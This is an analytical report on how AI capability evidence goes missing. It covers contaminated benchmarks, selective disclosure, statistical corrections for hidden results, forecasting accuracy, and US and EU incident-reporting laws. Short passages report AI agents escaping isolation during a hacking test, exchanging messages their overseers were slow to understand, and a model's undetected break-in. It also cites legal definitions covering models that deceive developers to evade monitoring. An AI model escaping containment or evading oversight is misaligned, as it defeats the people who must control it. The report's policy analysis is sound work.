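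Test questions sometimes end up in the training data. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, uses the example of SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026. Ganhotra lists contamination and wrong answer keys among the known problems with such benchmarks, and argues that every leaderboard should publish an audit trail with checks for leaked questions and a second score on any cleaner subset of the test.

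### When the examiner sells the textbooks

Keeping test questions secret makes leaks less likely, but the test's owner may have a conflict of interest. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point to Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers and also ranks their models on private tests. Its listed customers included OpenAI and Cohere. Such a company has a reason to design tests that favor its clients. Even if everyone acted in good faith, the clients' models might score higher because the same experts may write the training data and grade the answers.

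Bansal and Maini simulated the good-faith case, using AI models in place of the experts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a Mistral model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each judged the two copies' answers to about 800 new questions. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o was almost evenly split. On an Arena-style scale, the Claude-trained copy was 81 points ahead when Claude judged and 7 points behind when GPT-4o judged.

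The choice of judge therefore reversed the ranking, although language models are known to favour their own writing and human experts may be less partial. The experiment shows only that the bias is possible, and Bansal and Maini say they don't see it in Scale AI's actual rankings. They propose that private evaluators publicly disclose their financial ties to the developers they rank, which would take little effort and reveal nothing about the test.

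### What developers leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project, scores AI developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score fell from 58 to 40 between the last two editions. The newer edition changed some indicators and scored companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the same companies disclosed less. For example, if ten companies stayed at 58 and three newcomers scored 10, the average would drop to about 47.

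In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in part by comparing successive releases from the same developer. They read 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each from 0 to 3 for how much detail it gave on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of data labelers.

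Reporting on the environment declined most clearly, with the average score falling from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Meta, Google and Anthropic reported less about bias over time, though the average across developers rose again in the last quarter studied. Only 8% of developers' reports covered data labour.

Developers' own evaluations averaged 0.77 for detail and outsiders' averaged 2.64, but this comparison is unfair to developers because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for work on the subjects being scored. A developer's report that doesn't cover bias, for example, gets a zero for it, while an outside study that doesn't cover bias is left out of the sample.

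They also interviewed ten people from AI developers, whose answers help distinguish results that companies withhold from tests they never run. One said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies "just don't report anything" to avoid looking bad. Another said that companies run an evaluation if it helps sell the product, affects business metrics or is required by regulation. Ten interviews can't show how common either reason is. But developers used to publish environmental figures, so lack of a method can't explain why they stopped.

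Companies publish more about subjects that suit them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed more than 150 documents on 13 organisations and found that the public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs. The public still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. Companies may publish usage figures partly because the figures are good advertising.

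### Reports on dangerous capabilities

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) describes how system cards can mislead when they report tests for dangerous abilities. A company may test a model only with its safeguards switched on. The model then refuses and gets a low score, which is weak evidence of what it could do after a jailbreak. In tests of general ability, companies have compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. The same system card can therefore make a model look both safer and more impressive than it is.

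Companies also change published tests. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted the multiple-choice questions of a laboratory-protocol benchmark into open-ended ones. This made the test harder and more realistic, but readers can't compare the new scores with older ones unless they know exactly what changed.

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological benchmarks. Under STREAM, a company should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods and the number of runs. It should also state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and describe any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If a detail would help someone build a weapon, the company can give it to an independent body, which then vouches for it in the report.

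McCaslin and colleagues say the standard is for assessing how a test is reported, not the quality of the test. It also does little about unreported tests, because none of the criteria in its summary checklist requires a company to list every test it ran. A company could run ten tests, document the six most reassuring ones perfectly and get full marks.

### Old models in new papers

Academic papers tend to understate what AI can do because researchers often test outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor searched a research database for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026. An AI model screened 112,303 records for them and identified 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task in fields such as medicine, law and coding.

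In the 12,668 papers where the comparison was possible, the best model tested trailed the best one publicly available at the time of the test by a median of 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap widened by about 4 points a year.

The 10.45 figure depends heavily on guessed dates, because only 18% of the papers with readable full text reported when the tests took place. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed a date 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowered the median gap to 3.83 points. In the 746 usable papers that stated a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record their dates may also be more careful to test recent models, so the gap in the other papers could be larger than 3.52 points.

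This uncertainty matters a lot for judging whether researchers chose outdated models, but it matters less to their readers. Someone who reads a paper on the day it comes out wants to know how far its model is behind the best one available that day. Gringras and Salahshoor came close to measuring this when they set the assumed delay to zero, which gave a median gap of 14.84 points. Even that figure leaves out models that companies use only internally.

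In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or an earlier model. However, most of these 810 papers gave the model's name only as "ChatGPT", which the audit counted as GPT-3.5. A rule that accounted for the date lowered the overall median gap to 9.01.

Many papers also say too little about elicitation. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, only 21% of the full texts said whether it was on. To show how much such choices could matter, Gringras and Salahshoor took a score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and applied nine downgrades, such as removing tools and using a weaker model, which reduced it to 9.9%. That figure is best read as an example of how losses can accumulate, because only three of the nine steps use direct measurements, each of those three also involves a change of model, and the losses are multiplied as if they were independent. The calculation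 also uses a benchmark that OpenAI had already retired.

These limits would matter less if papers confined their conclusions to the models they tested, but an estimated 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI or language models in general. A study of a small, cheap model without tools can thus be summarized as "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a policy brief may repeat that claim a year later.

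Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that papers reporting failure used older models than papers reporting success. The models in papers with negative conclusions were 0.29 points closer to the frontier, with a 95% interval from 0.79 points closer to 0.20 further away. Readers therefore can't dismiss the negative papers as a group for using worse models. But Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so nobody knows how many of the failures would now be successes.

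### Do failures go missing?

Unpublished failures are a well-known problem in medicine, and researchers can measure it because regulators hold records of trials that never reached a journal. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US drug regulator's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published literature. The regulator considered about half of the trials positive, but 94% of the published ones appeared positive.

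AI research has no comparable register of tests, so no one can calculate an equivalent figure for AI. Gringras and Salahshoor could examine only papers that had appeared, and Yang and Chen could examine only submitted models. There is good evidence, though, that some companies' weak results go unpublished. Meta did not publish the scores of its unreleased variants, and, if the Financial Times was right, Google DeepMind did not publish some research on its own models' weaknesses.

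Developers have the opposite incentive when they report on dangerous abilities. A model's failure to help with a biological weapon is good news for its developer, which might prefer to withhold a success. A reader who corrected every company report for missing failures would therefore conclude that models are even less dangerous than system cards suggest.

Academics probably have less reason to hide an AI model's failures, since a paper about something AI can't do may attract as much attention as one about something it can. They may still leave out dull results of either kind. A missing test of a released model, unlike a missing drug trial, is often easy to replace, because anyone with access can run it again. Outsiders can't do this once the developer withdraws the model, and they never could for Meta's private variants.

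## How forecasters can correct for hidden evidence

A forecaster who knows that results are missing still has to decide which way to move an estimate and how far. Other fields have faced this problem for longer. Ecologists estimate how many fish they haven't caught, and epidemiologists estimate this week's infections weeks before all the reports arrive. Five methods from statistics and economics can help with AI. The numbers in the worked examples are invented unless a source is given.

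### Updating on silence

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a model with a certain dangerous ability, and a 60% chance that the public would have heard by now if it did. In 100 such situations, 30 companies have the ability, and the public hears about 18 of them. It hears nothing about the other 12, or about the 70 companies without the ability. So of the 82 companies the public hears nothing about, 12 have the ability, or about 15%.

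If *p* is the forecaster's initial probability and *d* is the chance that a real ability would have become public, the general formula is

$$P(\text{real} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}$$

With *d* at 10%, the answer is about 28%, barely below the starting point. The result depends mostly on *d*, but people who argue from silence often don't estimate it. Forecasters can estimate *d* by multiplying the chances of passing each step between a capability and public knowledge of it. If a real ability has a 70% chance of passing each of four steps (detection, verification, disclosure and notice), *d* is about 24%.

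The method can give a badly wrong estimate when a forecaster treats a long silence as many separate pieces of evidence. Suppose a real ability has a 20% chance of becoming public each quarter. If the quarters are independent, five silent ones lower the estimate from 30% to 12%. But if a single confidentiality agreement explains the whole silence, the last four quarters add no evidence, and the estimate should stay where it was after the first, at about 26%. The formula also assumes that *d* is the same for every ability, while a company may be most careful to hide the most dangerous ones.

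### The argument from absent disasters

In 2026 sceptics used an argument from silence against the alarm about Claude Mythos. As Epoch AI summarised it, GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe, so the alarm was probably exaggerated. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes another critic, who thought the model "smells overhyped" partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate it.

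In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin was evenly split on the question but gave little weight to the absence of disasters. He offered four other explanations for it: safeguards were working, most break-ins were still undetected, criminals were slow to change their methods, or Mythos was far ahead of anything attackers had.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the alarming claims are true. For the public to see an AI-enabled disaster within a couple of months, attackers would have to get past a model's safeguards, choose to cause serious damage and succeed, and someone would have to trace the attack to AI. If each of these four steps has an even chance, *d* is one in 16, and seeing no disaster lowers the probability that the claims are true from 50% to 48%. Even if *d* were 30%, the probability would fall only to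 41%. For Mythos itself, *d* was even smaller, because only about 50 organisations had access.

Later disclosures showed that the earlier lack of reported incidents was weak evidence that none had occurred. For example, the April break-in by one of Anthropic's models was not a disaster, but nobody noticed it until July.

Attack statistics are slightly better evidence for the sceptics. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. For flaws added within 90 days of publication, the median delay between publication and listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend. A sudden leap in attackers' speed should have shortened that delay. However, the catalogue reflects only attacks that someone detected, and the 2026 figures cover only flaws published by mid-July.

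A forecaster can learn much more from direct tests than from either kind of silence, and both AISI's results and Epoch AI's index put Mythos ahead of earlier models. The effects on defence were also visible, with Firefox's monthly security fixes rising from 25 in January to 423 in April, according to Wiblin. He did withdraw his earlier description of Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", but his reason was gaps in Anthropic's evidence rather than the absence of disasters. The company had not shown that the model could break into a well-protected iPhone or combine enough flaws to take over every major operating system.

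### Correcting for reporting lag

When reports arrive late, the latest counts are always too low, and a rising trend can look flat or falling. Epidemiologists correct for this with nowcasting, which estimates the current number of cases from the incomplete reports so far. Beesley, Osthus and Del Valle (2022), in *Addressing delayed case reporting in infectious disease forecast modeling*, give the simplest version:

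$$\hat{N}(\infty) = \frac{N(d)}{\pi(d)}$$

Here *N*(*d*) is the number of cases reported after a delay of *d* weeks, and *π*(*d*) is the share of eventual reports that normally arrive by then. Johnson, Tang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data*. Four cases have been reported so far, and 40% of the eventual total normally would have been, so the expected total is 4/0.40 = 10. They estimate the 40% from the delays in earlier reports, then repeat the procedure for past dates to see how far off its estimates would have been.

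When few reports have arrived, a small error in the estimated share of cases reported can change the corrected total a lot. In the Puerto Rico dengue data that Beesley and colleagues used, only about 5% of eventual cases were reported in the first week, so a forecaster would have to multiply the first count by 20. If the true share that week were 4%, 100 early reports would mean 2,500 cases, not 2,000.

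Software flaws also take a long time to become public. In a sample of advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes flaws on to software makers, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. This delay matters most when the number of reported flaws is rising fast. New CVE records rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October, or about 16% a month. If a typical flaw takes three and a half months to become public and reports kept growing at that rate, finders reported about 70% more flaws in October than became public that month.

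The method assumes that delays stay the same, but AI could make them longer or shorter. If 30 flaws found in October are public by the end of the month, and 10% normally would be, the estimate is 300. If overloaded maintainers have become slower and the share is really 5%, the true number is 600. If AI has made fixes faster and the share is 20%, the true number is 150. Lbath and colleagues found some support for each possibility. In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed outside reports in a median of 36 to 45 days, but took 16 to 26 days for those that named an AI system as the finder. The Zero Day Initiative's latest median, by contrast, was 148 days, the longest in the series, though it covers only 28 fixed cases.

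Nowcasting also accounts only for evidence that will eventually become public. It can correct for a paper under a six-month embargo, but not for one that a company has decided never to publish. A forecaster should therefore treat the corrected count as a minimum.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second batch. If few of the second batch have marks, the lake probably holds many fish. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states the method's standard assumption, that the two samples are independent, and notes that researchers also use it to count software faults.

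Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program and another finds 150, with 30 in common. The first team found 30 of the second team's 150 flaws, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all the flaws, the program has 1,000. In general,

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers each team found and *m* is the number both found. The teams have seen 320 different flaws, so about 680 remain.

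This is usually too low, because some flaws are easier to find than others and both teams find the easy ones. The same three numbers could come from a program with 5,000 flaws:

| Type of flaw | Total | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 60 | 45 | 27 |
| Hard | 4,900 | 140 | 105 | 3 |
| All | 5,000 | 200 | 150 | 30 |

Within each row, the teams work independently and the formula gives the right answer. In the combined data, the easy flaws account for 27 of the 30 matches, and the estimate falls to a fifth of the true number. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) shows mathematically that the estimate can be far too low when some individuals are much easier to catch than others. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) points out that very different hidden populations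 can fit the observed catches equally well, so collecting more of the same data may not reveal the problem.

Some flaws seem easy for AI scanners to find and others hard. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) had models scan the same code five times. Of the 158 flaws that both Claude and Snyk's conventional scanner reported, 134 appeared in all five of Claude's runs. But of the models' 161 other findings, 80 appeared in only one run. Two runs of one model are therefore a poor substitute for two independent teams. Snyk sells the conventional scanner, and the findings that appeared once may include many false alarms.

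False alarms and missed matches both push the estimate up. If 50 of each team's findings were false and none of them matched, removing them would leave 150 and 100 real findings and lower the estimate from 1,000 to 500. If the teams described 10 of their 30 shared flaws so differently that nobody matched them, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where errors in genetic tests create "ghost" animals that researchers never catch again.

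*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for fuzzing, in which a program feeds software many unusual inputs, because the runs aren't independent and two crashes may or may not have the same cause. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) adds that an estimate may be of little use when developers change the code quickly, because they introduce new flaws as they fix old ones.

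The method can still work if the sources fail for different reasons. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) tested it on AI agents' actions in a system where the true number was known. Two of the logs lost records when their relays went down, while a third source showed what the agents had changed by the end. With all the sources, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. With only the two logs, it did in 10, because the same outage had affected both. In other tests, the estimate failed and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

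A forecaster who wants to count AI incidents should compare developers' reports with victims' reports rather than comparing two databases that rely on the same newspapers.

### Modelling the decision to publish

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a way to correct for selection when researchers know something about its causes. The classic case is wages. Economists see what people earn only if they have jobs, and those who would earn little may choose not to work. For AI tests, one equation would describe the result and another the developer's decision to publish it. If the unexplained parts of both follow a normal distribution, the average published result is

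$$E[y \mid \text{published}] = \mu + \rho\sigma\lambda, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\phi(c)}{\Phi(c)}$$

Here *μ* is the true average, *σ* is the spread of the results, and *ρ* is the correlation between how high a result is and how willing the developer is to publish it. Φ(*c*) is the share published, and *φ*(*c*) is the height of the normal curve at *c*. The correction term *λ* is about 0.8 when developers publish half their results and about 0.2 when they publish 90%.

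Suppose true scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 10, and have a correlation of 0.5 with developers' willingness to publish them. If developers publish half of their results, the published scores will average 54. If they publish 90%, the average will be 51. When high scores are embarrassing, as they may be in tests for dangerous abilities, the correlation is negative. At −0.5, the averages would be 46 and 49.

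A forecaster sees the published averages but doesn't know *μ* or *ρσ*. The forecaster can work out both by comparing two groups of developers that have equally capable models and differ only in how much they publish. Suppose a new law raises the publication rate to 90% for some developers, while similar developers that it doesn't cover still publish half. The published averages differ by 3 points and the values of *λ* differ by 0.6, so *ρσ* is 3 / 0.6 = 5 and the true average is 54 − 0.8 × 5 = 50.

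One way to correct for hidden evidence is to use a variable that affects disclosure but not capability. Company size is unsuitable because large companies may both publish differently and have better models. If a disclosure law covers only companies above a certain revenue, a forecaster could compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it. This comparison would fail if the law led companies to skip evaluations they expected to go badly.

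Without such a variable, the model can separate capability from selection only by assuming a normal distribution, and a modest error in that assumption can produce a confident wrong answer. The forecaster also has to know how many results went unpublished. AI research has no register of tests, so for now Heckman's method is more useful for deciding what data to collect than for producing estimates.

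### Worst-case bounds

Charles Manski, another economist, asked what incomplete data can establish without any assumption about why some of it is missing. His answer was to fill the gaps with the lowest possible values, then with the highest. If developers publish a share *s* of their tests, and a share *a* of the published ones are alarming, the true share *A* must satisfy

$$sa \le A \le sa + (1-s)$$

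Suppose companies run 100 tests and publish 64, of which 10 have alarming results. If none of the 36 unpublished tests had alarming results, the true share of alarming results is 10%, and if all of them did, it is 46%. The range is always as wide as the share of tests left unpublished, here 36 points, however many tests the companies run.

Forecasters can narrow the range by making extra assumptions. If a forecaster is sure that companies are at least as likely to withhold an alarming result as a reassuring one, the lower limit rises to 16%, the share among published tests. For results that companies like to show off, the same reasoning lowers the upper limit instead. A forecaster who can't tell whether companies would rather hide or publicize a given result has to keep the full range.

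Real data can leave very wide bounds. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, of which 2,290 named an AI system as the finder. Most records name no tool, so the share of flaws found with AI's help could be anywhere from 2.6% to nearly 100%. The same months of 2025 had 39,638 records. If discovery without AI grew by no more than 50%, AI helped to find at least a third of the 2026 flaws. This lower bound is more informative than 2.6%, but it depends on the 50% limit and on the assumption that the number of records rose only because people found more flaws.

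Theodoro shows the tradeoff between caution and precision when counting agents' actions. An interval that assumed the sources were independent was about 24 actions wide and contained the true count in 90% of the runs. Allowing for moderate dependence widened the interval to 40 actions, and it then contained the true count in 98% of the runs. These settings were chosen after the results were known, so the percentages may be too high.

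The bounds fail if nobody knows how many tests there were. If the companies in the example might have run 500 tests, the range grows to between 2% and 89%. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) asks AI developers to report the number of runs and the cost of failed ones along with the vulnerabilities they find, and says this need not reveal sensitive details. Worst-case bounds also need a highest possible value, so they work for percentages but not for quantities such as the damage from a future attack.

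### Indirect signals

A company can keep a model secret more easily than everything it does because of the model. It may buy more computing power, hire specialists or change its prices, and its employees may start to behave differently. All of these can have innocent explanations:

| Signal | What it might mean | Common false positive |
|---|---|---|
| A large purchase of computing power | A bigger training run | More customers to serve, or fear of a shortage |
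| Job advertisements for biosecurity experts | An alarming test result | A new legal duty |
| Falling prices for exploits | AI has made them easier to find | A broker's marketing, or weaker demand |
| Departures and leaks | Staff have seen something worrying | Pay, burnout or office politics |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has made a breakthrough, and that a signal such as increased hiring appears in 60% of companies that have made one and 30% of those that haven't. Seeing the signal raises the probability to 18%. A second signal of the same strength, such as large chip purchases, raises it to 31% if the two are independent. But if the company is hiring and buying chips because it has just raised money, the signals have one cause, and the forecaster should count them once.

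Forecasters can also learn from how well-informed outsiders behave. Wiblin observed that security firms, banks and governments with private information about Mythos seemed to be acting as if Anthropic's claims were true. He added that non-disclosure agreements or a wish to stay on good terms with Anthropic might explain their behaviour.

Public records also contain some indirect signals. Lbath and colleagues found that first-time finders received 70% of the credits in the 2026 CVE records that name a finder, up from 51% in 2025, after three years of decline. This suggests that AI tools have let newcomers find vulnerabilities. More generous bounties could have a similar effect, but they would have to have been introduced just as the share began to rise.

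### Did forecasters need the correction?

If hidden evidence badly misleads the public, outsiders should underestimate AI progress and insiders should forecast it more accurately. At first sight, the results fit this prediction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters, who have the best records on world events, underestimated AI progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who took what the leaders predicted within six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done fairly well.

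Most of the errors are too large for hidden models to explain, however. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, so the forecast was off by a year or more. Shlegeris estimates that inside information is worth a preview of 2.5 months, which would have removed only part of that error. There was also public evidence that the forecast was too low. OpenAI's o3 had reached 24% in December 2024, so a score of 32% two years later would have required a sharp slowdown.

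Todd attributes his forecasting errors to two mistakes in reading public data. Progress had sped up in 2024, but he wasn't sure the faster pace would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully recognized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Neither correction required access to a secret model. He says he had made both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

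Forecasts about mathematics missed by even more. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry million-dollar prizes, in about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a large forecasting project, reported that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of them by 2040. Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, in November 2026. No company was hiding a model that could do this in 2024, so inside information could not have corrected the first forecast.

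The company leaders' better record is hard to interpret. They may have done well because they had seen unreleased models, or because they always promise investors fast progress and progress happened to be fast. One 18-month period isn't enough to tell which. Todd also scored mostly forecasts of benchmarks, revenue and other measures that rose quickly. Most forecasters correctly expected little visible effect on economic growth and employment.

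A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 gives a more detailed test. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

| Measure | When the survey opened | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
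| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Some of the error in the revenue forecast came from outdated information. The $4.7 billion baseline used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, but the total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4 times. The same growth from the newer figure would have given about $22 billion, which removes roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose almost fivefold in a year.

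Expecting companies to hide evidence seems to have made the Cybench forecasts worse. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen respondents. Many thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because they could bring unwelcome scrutiny, but the companies reported them anyway. Other respondents thought the benchmark was hard, so the expectation of concealment explains only part of the 20-point miss.

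Those respondents were forecasting the best published score, so expecting companies to keep their best models secret was a reason to guess lower. Someone estimating what those models can do should guess higher for the same reason. Forecasting records can test only the first kind of correction, because a model that stays secret has no published score to check a forecast against. Even a forecaster with a perfect record on public benchmarks could be badly wrong about such a model.

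## How regulators can obtain hidden evidence

Governments can order AI companies to disclose what forecasters can only estimate. Which kind of order works depends on why the evidence is missing. A deadline for reporting incidents doesn't help if nobody has noticed the incident, and outside testing is a slow way to get a result that a company already has in its files.

| Instrument | Where it helps | What it misses |
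|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Detection, by committing a company to test for certain dangers | Dangers the company chose not to list |
| Confidential report to government | Disclosure | Anything the company never assessed |
| Incident deadline | Disclosure, once the company knows | Incidents nobody noticed |
| Outside audit | Verification of what the company says | Changes between audits |
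| Evaluators inside the company | Detection and verification | Whatever the agreed scope excludes |
| Whistleblower protection | Disclosure against managers' wishes | Facts that no protected employee knows |

### What the laws require

Three American states have passed laws that combine several of these instruments, but only California's applies in December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still listed the act's starting date as 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

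In the EU, duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. A Code of Practice sets out how the companies that sign it will comply.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes, for signatories |
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and Attorney General | AI Office |
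| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Reports on internal use | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | Summary every three months | General framework, and in some cases a detailed model report |
| Outside checks | None required | None required | Yearly audit from 2028 | Independent model evaluations |
| Public incident totals | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 | None required |

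The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new release, a summary of their tests for catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as this summary. In Illinois, the duty to publish a framework starts only in 2028.

Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. They also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

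The public will see very little of the rest. All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records requests, and the yearly totals are anonymised. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but the first public count of incidents is not due until 2027. Like other incident counts, it will partly reflect how hard companies look for incidents.

Penalties are small. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York and Illinois can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million. They also require large developers to register and will publish a list of those that do. According to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026), failing to register in New York costs $1,000 a day, so a company could stay off the list for a year for $365,000.

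### What counts as an incident

The three states share a narrow definition of a "critical safety incident". It covers death or injury caused by stolen model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

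As far as is publicly known, nobody died or was injured in the 2026 agent incidents, so only the clause on deception could apply to them. OpenAI's agents escaped isolation during a test of hacking skill. The test wasn't designed to provoke deception, but lawyers could argue over whether the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI makes that judgement first, and because the reports are confidential, outsiders can't easily check whether it treated the case as reportable.

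Even when an incident must be reported, the deadline often matters less than how soon someone detects the incident. If the break-ins by Anthropic's models had qualified as reportable, a regulator would have learned of them under New York's 72-hour rule four days before the public did, but the oldest break-in had gone unnoticed since April.

The starting point for the deadline could matter more than its length. California counts from when a developer discovers an incident. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) counts from either such a belief or a formal determination, without specifying which applies if they differ. At OpenAI, one team saw signs of the agents' messages about eight weeks before the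 security team understood them. Illinois's wording would give a prosecutor better grounds for arguing that the count began when the first team saw the signs.

### Models that never leave the company

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the California, New York and EU rules and a proposed federal law, and finds three gaps in how they treat internal deployment.

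One problem with the California and New York laws is their unclear scope. Both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model to itself never has to publish a release report on it. The company's framework must cover the decision to use a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word, so a company could classify months of heavy use as research.

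The rules are also written for products that stay the same between assessments. Suppose a company assesses an internal model in January, then retrains it daily and gives it new tools throughout February. If the company considers each change minor, it may never have to make a new disclosure under its own criteria, even though the model is much more capable by March.

Regulators depend on companies to tell them what evidence exists. The proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but they would need to know which company to ask. California and New York receive summaries of risk assessments without the underlying data, and neither state's law sets up a way to check the summaries.

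The summaries may also come too late. Anthropic used Mythos widely inside the company for 42 days before announcing it. If reports are due every 91 days, a 42-day period of internal use that starts at a random point in the cycle has a 46% chance of including a due date. California lets the developer choose another "reasonable schedule", while New York and Illinois require the state to agree to any different schedule.

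Kwon and Casper's account of the EU is less convincing. They argue that most internal models are covered, because a company that builds a model into a working system should count as having placed the model on the market. But they also write that regulators would receive only a high-level framework for internal models, because the detailed model report is due when a model goes on the market. If the first argument is right, the detailed report should be due for most internal models too. The first argument relies on a recital, an explanatory passage with less legal force than the articles of the law, so it would be unwise to count on it.

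Illinois passed its law after that analysis. The law adds audits, which could help with verification, but it keeps the narrow definition of "deploy" and still doesn't define "extensively".

Kwon and Casper suggest judging when a model's use becomes extensive by what the model does, such as doing work the company relies on or accessing sensitive systems. This test fits the risk well, but regulators would have to trust the company's description. A threshold for the total computing power used to run the model would be easier to check, although a harmless model might exceed it and a dangerous one might not.

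### What an internal-use report could contain

Regulators could deal with the timing problem by tying reports to events. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues propose a single report that would satisfy SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU Code. A developer would write one whenever it started using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this was safe. For Mythos, the report would have been due around 24 February, when wide internal use began.

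The guide generally limits the report to the most capable or riskiest internal model, which keeps the work manageable. Information about insider threats would go mainly to regulators, since publishing it could help a disloyal employee.

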